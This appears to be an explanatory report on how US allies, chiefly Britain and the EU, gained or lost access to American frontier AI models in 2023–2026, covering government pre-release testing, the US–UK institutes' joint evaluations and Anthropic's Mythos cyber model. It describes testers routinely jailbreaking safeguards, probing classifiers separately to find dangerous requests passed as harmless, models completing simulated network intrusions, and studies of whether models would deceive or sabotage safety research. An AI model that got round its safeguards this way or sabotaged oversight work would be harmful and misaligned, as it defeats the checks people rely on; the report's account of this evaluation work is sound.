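# Allied access to American frontier AI models: US–UK testing, unequal information and proposed access agreements

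## The kinds of access and the bodies that test models

Governments allied to the United States depend on American companies for the most capable artificial intelligence. They want to test new models for dangers before public release, use the models themselves, and know what other testers have found. For some years the companies largely set the terms of access, but in 2026 the US government intervened. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its latest models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, focuses on this order. Reports emerged in September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British government testers until a US review. A month later a British minister announced that the testers had access to the latest models,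 according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

### Frontier models and who makes them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, and the models that qualify change quickly. In May 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples. By October, British testers were working on Gemini 4 Argon. Access to last year's model therefore settles little for an ally, because the argument is nearly always about access to the next one.

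Every such model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers of open (or "open-weight") models publish the weights for anyone to download, run, alter or inspect. Developers of closed models keep the weights on servers they control and let outsiders use the model only through a chat product or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers.

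The leading closed models come from a handful of American firms, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Few companies anywhere can afford the computing power needed to train them. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney, which argues that Australia should not try to build a frontier model, notes that none of the other countries investing in their own models has matched the best American or Chinese ones. Chinese models raise fewer questions of access because their developers publish the weights of many of the strong ones, which anyone can then test. Testing a closed American model requires permission from the company that made it and, lately, from the American government as well.

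### Four meanings of "access"

Testing access is permission to examine a model to measure its capabilities, risks and safeguards. Its most valuable form is pre-release testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before customers can use it, while the developer can still change it or hold it back. Governments have a particular reason to do some of this testing themselves, because their institutes can draw on national security information, as CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out. Without knowledge that states keep secret, it is hard to judge whether a model's answer would really help somebody make a chemical weapon.

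Use access is permission to use a model for practical work. It matters most in cyber defence, where a model that finds unknown flaws in software lets its holder repair them before an attacker with a similar model can exploit them, so a delay of weeks can be harmful. Anthropic's Mythos is unusually good at finding such flaws. According to Grimm's newsletter essay *Getting frontier access*, which urges European governments to secure access through their own AI security institutes, the US government uses Mythos to patch its own systems, and the National Security Agency uses it for attack. Some organisations outside government can use Mythos for defence through Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

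Ordinary commercial access, the kind any paying customer has, can be withdrawn, even though it looks like the most secure of the four. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended the two models for all its customers to avoid the difficulties of complying with an order about foreign nationals. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) says this shows that the US government can withdraw a model from service, and presents that power as a threat to Britain's ability to protect its critical infrastructure.

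The last kind of access is information about test results. A government that never tests a model itself can still learn what others found, from a published report or through a private channel such as the US–UK testing partnership. It can lose this information even if nobody refuses a request. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November 2026 Associated Press story in La Nación, reports that the American government's testing body has stopped publishing its research, and that Congress started asking why in August.

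In the autumn of 2026, Britain's access to frontier models, whether to test them or to use them, varied by model. In a letter published in September, the British testing institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1, so Britain could neither test nor use it at that point. In October the minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing Google's latest model, Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he also said in that speech that two government pilots had used frontier AI for defence and found more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities.

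RUSI instead divides access by community. Governments want to see and assess a model. Independent evaluators test it to give assurance to others. Cyber defenders, in research and industry, use it to find and fix vulnerabilities. That division works well for asking whom a company lets in. Sorting access by what the recipient can do is more useful for questions about states, because one government is at once a tester, a defender of its own networks, a customer and a reader of other people's findings, usually through separate offices that do not all get the same treatment. The fourfold division also covers ordinary customers and governments that only hear about results, neither of which is a community in RUSI's scheme. RUSI also complains that "trusted partner" and "preview access", two phrases common in American policy in 2026, describe a political standing without specifying what the holder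 may do with the model, and this complaint applies to both schemes.

### What a tester receives

The developer first gives the tester an interface, normally an API account. Testers send the model questions and tasks, often in large numbers, and record its answers and refusals. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, call this black-box access and put it at the bottom of a three-level scale taken from earlier research. They wrote about private evaluators, but the scale applies equally well to government testers. Black-box testing catches flaws, but it limits testers to the inputs they think of and can mislead them about why the model responded as it did.

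Testers doing serious work on dangerous capabilities also need the developer to supply a version with reduced safeguards. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. If a model refuses to write attack code, testers learn little about whether it could, and a determined user may later find a way round the refusal (a "jailbreak"). Testers still need the ordinary version to find out whether the safeguards withstand attack. In other tests, they look for behaviour that nobody requested, such as deception or sabotage, or measure how much a malicious person gains from the model's help.

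The middle level of access, called "grey-box", includes documentation of how the developer trained the model, which protections it added and what it found in its own tests. Testers may also see the model's unedited reasoning or the probability it gave to each possible next word, and may be able to train it further on their own data. Documentation matters because testers usually work before release on a checkpoint, a version saved during development, and need to know what the developer still intends to change.

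Companies rarely grant the last kind of access, which is to internal records such as the reasons behind design choices, full evaluation findings and security plans. They fear for their trade secrets, and some give outsiders almost nothing on unreleased models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but doesn't define it. About 40 specialists worked on the problem with RUSI, whose *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that there was still no shared operational definition of access. An announcement that an institute "has access" to a model may therefore mean a few days of prompting or months of work with unprotected versions and the developer's notes, and outsiders generally cannot tell which.

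Testing through an interface takes place on computers under the developer's control, so the developer can log, limit and end it. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, propose a version of this as a compromise in which outside researchers get the minimum access their work requires and the model stays gated. Giving a tester a copy of the weights would remove most of the developer's control. The tester could run the model without the company's filters or monitoring, train away its refusals and keep using it after relations soured, and a thief who stole the file from the tester could do the same. Hurel and colleagues count model theft and access that outlasts its purpose among the main risks of opening models to evaluators, though they think full inspection, including of the weights, probably gives the most accurate assessments. An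 ally that tests through an interface learns about a model but still depends on the supplier. Holding the weights would end that dependence, but only for that model and only if the ally had the computing power to run it.

### Four public bodies

The AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is the British government's research body for the risks of advanced AI. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham dissolved the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office (Verdict, *The fall of DSIT*). AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Developers supply models under voluntary agreements and can decline. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused twice within a month.

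Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It has since been renamed CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" replacing "AI", in line with the presidential order reported in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, though NIST still lists assessments under the older abbreviation. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons.

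CAISI must also guard American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation, which makes it an awkward partner for a government that wants to regulate. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, by the time it announced agreements with those three companies. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press story in La Nación.

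The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House policy office, handled many of the government's requests to AI companies in 2026. Its head, Sean Cairncross, has managed CAISI jointly with the president's science adviser since about April, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The office is also responsible for the administration's voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which the White House finalised in August but did not publish, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. ONCD refused a non-profit group's request for the key documents, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. However, RUSI remarks of the June order to Anthropic that the government can also command what a company has been offering freely.

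The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. It is the only one of the four bodies with a published legal power to demand information from developers and evaluate their models. But RUSI judges that companies are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator.

Because there are several kinds of access and several gatekeepers, any claim that allies are excluded should specify who is excluding whom, from what, and for how long. Even who is doing the excluding can be hard to establish. Kelly described the events of September 2026 as Anthropic declining to submit a model, while according to the Bloomberg account in NDTV Profit, the Trump administration told Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their models until US authorities had judged them secure. British testers went without access in either case, but a British minister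 who wants access to the next model needs to know whether to approach the company or the White House.

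## 2023 to 2025: the US–UK testing partnership

The partnership began at the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Rishi Sunak (2023) complained that, until that week, only the companies that built the models had tested their safety. He announced that governments and companies would now test models together before release, and he welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models".

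The UK government, as chair, published the terms in *Safety Testing* (2023). Leaders of ten countries and the European Union attended the session, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. China had signed the summit's general declaration on AI risks but is not on the list of participants for this session. Those present agreed that models should be tested before and after release, and governments planned to build up their own ability to test them. No company committed at the session to supplying a particular model or giving testers a minimum period with it. The Press and Journal, a Scottish newspaper, later described the companies' part of the agreement as a voluntary scheme.

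In the terms, governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluated the frontier models "developed within their countries", working with other governments "as appropriate". They planned to share the results with countries where the models would be sold, if they could do so safely. Since nearly all the models were American, the United States would oversee the testing and Britain would receive the results, although the terms also left countries where models were deployed free to protect their own citizens. In practice Britain did better, because American companies dealt directly with its new institute.

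### The memorandum of April 2024

US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and UK Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan signed a memorandum of understanding on cooperation between their countries' AI safety institutes on 1 April 2024, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. Governments use such memoranda to record intentions without making a treaty.

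The British summary, in the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), lists only intentions. The institutes "intend to" develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods and infrastructure, do technical research together, explore staff exchanges, and carry out at least one joint test. The test was to be on a "publicly accessible" model, meaning one that any customer could already use, so the two governments could have run it without asking a company for special access.

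They also intended to share information across all their work, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The reference to contracts is important because an institute usually tests an unreleased model under an agreement with the developer. If that agreement makes a finding confidential, the memorandum doesn't override it, so even the two closest partners could share only what the developer's terms allowed.

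Donelan told MPs about the memorandum two weeks later, in the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), and presented it as a way to follow through on the Bletchley commitments. But no company was a party to the memorandum. It gave neither government a right to any model and did not require either to help the other obtain one.

The institutes gained access to models through separate agreements with the developers. Before Anthropic released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it let AISI test a near-final version, and AISI shared its results with the American institute. On 29 August, the American institute announced its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes memoranda under which the institute would receive major new models before and after release. The institute planned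 to work closely with its British partner to give the companies feedback on safety improvements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that these memoranda were not legally binding either.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the agreement, and SC Media quoted him as saying it was important "that this happens at the national level". He probably meant federal rather than state testing, because California's legislature was passing its own AI safety bill that week. He added that the US "needs to continue to lead".

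### The joint tests of late 2024

Within four months the institutes had gone beyond their planned test and examined two models before release. The first was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and the second was OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. These tests are now of interest for how two governments examined the same unreleased model. Both models are long obsolete, and their scores are no guide to what current models can do.

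MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) puts "joint" in quotation marks because the two institutes had each run their own tests in parallel. They compared methods, discussed what the findings meant, and shared their first results with each developer before launch. Both bodies were then called the AI Safety Institute, so their technical reports use the labels US AISI and UK AISI.

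For many of the tasks, testers turned the model into an agent, a system that works through a job in steps using software tools. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task and the available tools. The model proposed a command, and the software ran it in an isolated computer environment and returned the output. This repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. Before running the full set of tasks, staff tried everything on a small practice set and read the results by hand, looking for faults in their own set-up that would make the model seem weaker than it was.

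The Claude test covered biology, cyberattack, software and AI development, and safeguards. The o1 test left out safeguards. The table gives the main scores from the summaries of the two tests, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The comparison models were earlier releases from the same two companies and, in the o1 test, the upgraded Claude.

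| Tasks (tester) | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level hacking challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

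In the third row, 0% means the model achieved no improvement and 100% means it matched the best human result. The other rows show the share of tasks solved.

Many of these gaps are too small to mean much. On the American hacking challenges, Claude solved 13 of 40 (32.5%) and the comparison model solved 14 (35%). On the same challenges, o1 solved three cryptography problems that none of the other models had solved, which was the clearest sign of a new ability in either test.

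The second row gives two figures for o1 because two official documents conflict. NIST's summary page gives 36%, which would put o1 ten points behind the best comparison model. The technical report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives 46%, which would put it level with that model. The report says the model had ten attempts at each challenge and needed only one success.

In biology, the US institute reported that Claude scored well below human experts on most multiple-choice questions about laboratory research, but beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when testers gave it bioinformatics software. AISI withheld its biology findings for both models. That may have been prudent, but it prevents anyone outside the two governments from comparing their judgments on biological risk.

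The safeguards test was the least reassuring. American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks on Claude, and in most cases the model gave answers it should have refused to give. AISI added its own jailbreaks and also routinely got round the safeguards. NIST said this was consistent with earlier research on other companies' models, so the weakness was not unique to Anthropic.

In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned against reading the results as showing whether a system was safe or fit for release. They had worked for a limited period and expected users to find methods they had missed. The version of o1 they received lacked some of the protections planned for the public one, and it handled software tools so badly that staff had to write workarounds. Neither institute could block a launch, so they could only report their findings to the developer and leave the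 decision to the company.

The American testers had help that was not available to AISI. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the cyber tests of o1, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

### New names and a narrower purpose

Both governments moved away from the language of AI safety in 2025. At the Paris AI summit in February, the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that about 60 other countries, including China, had accepted. In his speech there, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. British officials said they declined because the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security.

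Days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, concentrated its work on dangers such as weapons, cyberattack and serious crime, and dropped bias and discrimination from its remit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told Fortune (2025) that this risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". He had a point, but the narrower remit probably helped relations with Washington, since the new administration had little interest in algorithmic bias and a good deal in cyber and biological weapons.

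In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it to resist burdensome foreign regulation. Voluntary testing remained part of its job, so pre-release testing could continue.

A wider group of governments made a similar change. In November 2024 the United States convened the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, with Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea as the other members. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They compare testing methods and run joint exercises. The first exercise used Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had published, so the members needed no company's permission. Membership gave countries such as Japan and France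 a say in how to test models, but not access to unreleased models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The Technology Prosperity Deal

The testing partnership next appeared in the Technology Prosperity Deal, which the two governments signed on 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. The deal covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing, and the testing institutes are one item in a long list. In the text of the deal, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the governments say they intend to advance the partnership between CAISI and AISI by working towards best practice in measurement and standards, improving their understanding of the most advanced models, and exchanging staff. The White House claims in a summary, *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership.

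The deal's wording supports "refocuses" better than "strengthens". Unlike the 2024 memorandum, the item on the institutes does not commit them to share information across their work, and it does not mention pre-release access. The governments said the deal did not alter existing agreements, so the earlier memorandum presumably still applied. They also said it created no legal obligations or spending commitments. Either side could leave by written notice, which took effect after 180 days by default.

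They also tied the deal to trade, saying it would operate only "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a separate May 2025 agreement on tariffs and market access. Within three months, the United States invoked that condition and paused the work. In December 2025 Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Britain must make "substantial progress" in the trade talks before work could resume, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. American officials were frustrated by British rules on food and industrial goods. A British spokesperson said the government hoped to resume the partnership as quickly as possible.

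Work on the deal partly restarted in February 2026. CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports* relayed a Financial Times account, which Reuters could not verify, of talks on civil nuclear projects and a fusion summit. RIA Novosti's *СМИ* (2026), the Russian state news agency's digest of the same account, adds that the AI and quantum parts were not progressing. By late October 2026 the revival was still partial. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, judged the deal's future uncertain, with the two sides stuck on Britain's digital services tax and its online safety rules.

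None of these disputes involved AI model testing. The suspension did not necessarily reduce AISI's access to models, because the companies supplied them under their own agreements. But it showed that the Trump administration would withhold technical cooperation from a close ally until it got what it wanted on food standards or tax.

### What deeper access made possible

Meanwhile, the testers had been gaining more access to the companies' systems. On 12 September 2025, six days before the deal, Anthropic and OpenAI both published accounts of a year's work with the two institutes on safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a voluntary arrangement that began with consultations and became continuous testing, with access to the company's systems at various stages of development. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and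 UK AISI* (2025) presents the company as one of the first to make such agreements.

According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic gave government researchers internal security information and configurations that the public never sees. The researchers worked with early versions of the safeguards and with data from the classifiers, the separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. They then tried to bypass the protections.

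Someone attacking the finished product sees only that a request failed, and can't easily tell whether the model refused it or a classifier blocked it. With the classifier's data and a version of the model without the classifier, testers can examine each layer separately and look for dangerous requests that the classifier mistakes for harmless ones. They can then tell the developer which part failed, whereas the 2024 tests had mostly established that the safeguards could fail.

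NIST reported that CAISI had found security issues in both companies' systems, and that evaluations completed with UK AISI had led the companies to make concrete improvements. UK AISI said the work was meant to improve governments' understanding of the risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. eWeek pointed out that this help for developers is most valuable before launch.

All published accounts of this work come from the companies and the two institutes, each of which had reason to present it as a success. Outsiders could not check how many weaknesses the testers found or how many remained. Depth of access also varied by company. In a later study of whether models would sabotage safety research, AISI could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

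### Whose permission AISI had

By the end of 2025 Britain probably knew more about unreleased American models than any other foreign government, but it had no enforceable right to access them. Anthropic accurately lists its testing by AISI and CAISI among its voluntary commitments.

There was a case for voluntary testing. The developers gained free work from government specialists they could not hire, and had reason to be candid with people who could not fine them. RUSI's remark that companies hold back from the EU AI Office because it is a regulator suggests that they might have been less candid with Britain if it had held legal power over them. In under two years, voluntary testing had provided access to unreleased models and versions without safeguards, and had led to real repairs. But it depended on the developers' willingness and on their own government not objecting.

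The written agreements barely addressed the second condition. AISI got its models from companies, not from Washington, so the US government had no formal access to revoke. But it had great influence over the companies, and it had its own testers at CAISI, which signed up three more developers in May 2026 and did not need British help to see their models. The United States did not promise in either the 2024 memorandum, as Britain summarised it, or the Technology Prosperity Deal to leave AISI's arrangements alone, or even to consult London before interfering with them. If American officials asked a company to keep its next model from AISI and the company agreed, British ministers would have no agreement with either to invoke.

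## April to early June 2026: Britain tests Mythos and the EU waits

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic considered the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws too dangerous to release before better safeguards existed. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and allowed an attacker to crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in FFmpeg, a video tool that many programs use, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the fault.

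Previously, a foreign government that missed a model's pre-release testing could wait for the launch and pay for access like any other customer, but Mythos had no such launch. The flaws were also in software that banks, hospitals and ministries everywhere relied on, and European finance ministers soon demanded access for their countries' banks.

### How Anthropic chose the first users

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber-defence programme, began with 12 named participants, all American. They were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access, but Anthropic did not name them.

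Participants used the model through Anthropic's API or one of three American cloud services. They could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, examine finished programs from the outside, and stage mock attacks on their own networks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. After that it would charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments that models process). It promised a public report on the lessons within 90 days.

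An all-American list could still help users in other countries. When Microsoft or Apple repairs an operating system, customers in France and Japan get the patch too. But those patches don't fix flaws in software that a European bank or power company wrote for itself.

Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects, but for the time being it drew up the list itself. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio told Politico he was deeply concerned that technology companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle these risks. The company's control of access was also imperfect. Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that a small group from a private online forum got into Mythos without permission on the day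 of the announcement.

### What the British testers found

The AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated Mythos before Anthropic's announcement and published its results the Monday after, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. At the start of June, AISI was still the only body outside the United States known to have access, according to a Financial Times account relayed in Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*.

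Some of the tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

These challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across several machines. AISI had therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. Its 32 steps run from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Performance was still improving at AISI's cap of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might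 get further.

The simulation was easier than a real attack on a well-run network. The testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, common security tools were missing, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had network access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended targets. Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure reveals little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

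In May AISI tested a newer checkpoint. The checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10, according to the AISI post quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six completions of The Last Ones could be luck.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI could not yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

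Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and was launched without causing a catastrophe. AISI's tests are good independent evidence that Mythos Preview was better at attacking networks than earlier models, but they did not cover Anthropic's larger claim about flaws in every major operating system and browser.

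### What the European agencies knew

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in April that the government had already acted on AISI's findings. Politico spoke that month to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies elsewhere in Europe. Only Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic about Mythos, but it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder. The BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, said the talks had given the agency meaningful insight into how Mythos worked.

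The EU's own bodies disclosed even less. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, declined to say whether it was in contact with Anthropic. The EU AI Office had a regular dialogue with the company under the code of practice for general-purpose models, but questions about whether that dialogue covered Mythos or had led to access went unanswered. The office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a European Parliament hearing on 6 May that it had held some discussions with Anthropic but had not obtained the model, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic had declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because it came at short notice.

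European officials could read AISI's assessment, and by late May the Commission said it had received "extensive information" from Anthropic about the model's risks. But they could not run their own tests or use Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems. According to The Next Web, the European Central Bank called euro-area banks together after learning that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in financial software widely used across the eurozone. The warning was of limited use to banks that couldn't find out where the flaws were.

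Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, was less worried. He told the same Parliament hearing that companies were already successfully patching their own vulnerabilities with less sophisticated models, and that frontier AI was not "security's doomsday". But he too expected a painful few years.

### The White House objects to a longer list

Anthropic had chosen its first partners itself, but by the end of April it could not freely add more. It proposed giving Mythos access to roughly 70 more organisations, for a total of about 120, and the White House told the company it disagreed, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

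Besides security, US officials feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without affecting the government's own use of Mythos, which had already begun at the National Security Agency. If so, foreign banks and agencies would be competing with American ones for the same computing power. An Anthropic spokesperson denied this in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), saying "Compute is not a constraint" and adding that the company was talking to the government about bringing in others.

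At this point, Anthropic seems to have been deferring to an objection rather than obeying a legal order. It had reason to be accommodating, because it and the administration had only recently begun to repair relations after Anthropic refused to give the military unconditional use of its software, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026).

CNBC's sources, cited in Investor.bg's *Anthropic дава на ЕС достъп до АІ модела си Mythos*, said Anthropic had told Brussels that it needed Washington's permission to share Mythos. They also said the US administration generally opposed giving the model to foreign governments.

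### OpenAI's offer and Japan's request to the US Treasury

On 11 May, OpenAI offered the EU an alternative, a cybersecurity model called GPT-5.5-Cyber. George Osborne, the former British chancellor, led the discussions for OpenAI and wrote to the Commission with the offer. The company had also begun contacting member states. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson, welcomed OpenAI's initiative and compared Anthropic unfavourably with it. The Commission had met Anthropic four or five times but had not got as far as discussing access, according to Quartz (2026).

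GPT-5.5 was a serious substitute, since AISI had found that it performed at a similar level to Mythos on cyber tasks, according to TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5*. Semafor reported that the French company Mistral was also talking to European banks about supplying its own cybersecurity model. But the offer Europe already had came from a second American company, so accepting it would not make Europe less dependent on American suppliers.

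Japan approached the US government directly. On 12 May US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama and officials from Japan's three largest banks, MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho, in Tokyo. The American side indicated that it would "positively consider" giving the banks access to Mythos, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. The next day, *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (Yamaguchi, Uranaka and Nussey, 2026) quoted a source who expected the banks to have it within a fortnight. American banks already had access. Anthropic still only aimed to extend it to British and other European banks, and AISI's early access had not helped the British ones get it.

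Some reports in mid-May prematurely treated the Japanese banks' access as settled. On 2 June Katayama announced that the Japanese government and some financial institutions were joining Glasswing, according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026). She said her ministry and the US Treasury had agreed on this some time before. She did not name the institutions, but Kyodo's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security* cites a source who said MUFG and other leading banks were likely to be among them. Major Japanese banks had received GPT-5.5-Cyber the week before.

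### The June expansion and the offer to ENISA

The Japanese participants were part of a much larger intake. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries would join once they met the company's security requirements. In April, the White House had objected to an expansion about half that size. Anthropic said it had worked closely with its partners, the security industry and the US government on the expansion for several weeks, so the administration had presumably dropped its objection.

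The newcomers included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, and many supplied software that others depended on. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

The first 50 or so partners had by then found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic said the slow part was now checking the flaws, reporting them and getting patches out, rather than finding them. An organisation that joined in June therefore still had much of the work ahead of it. It also had little time, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

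The EU also appeared close to getting access. Commission officials went to San Francisco on 28 May to ask Anthropic for it. Anthropic offered to admit ENISA to Glasswing, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) dates the offer to late May. On 1 June the Commission welcomed "potential future access", and ENISA confirmed the offer but said the conditions were still under discussion.

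One open question was how much access Anthropic might gain to European systems while ENISA was using Mythos. The concern was reasonable, because an agency that uses an outside company's model to look for flaws in its own software may have to send that software to the company's servers, and the company could then learn about the flaws too. The June directive came before the two sides had settled the terms, and the EU lost its chance within days of receiving the offer, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts.

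### Why Britain got access first

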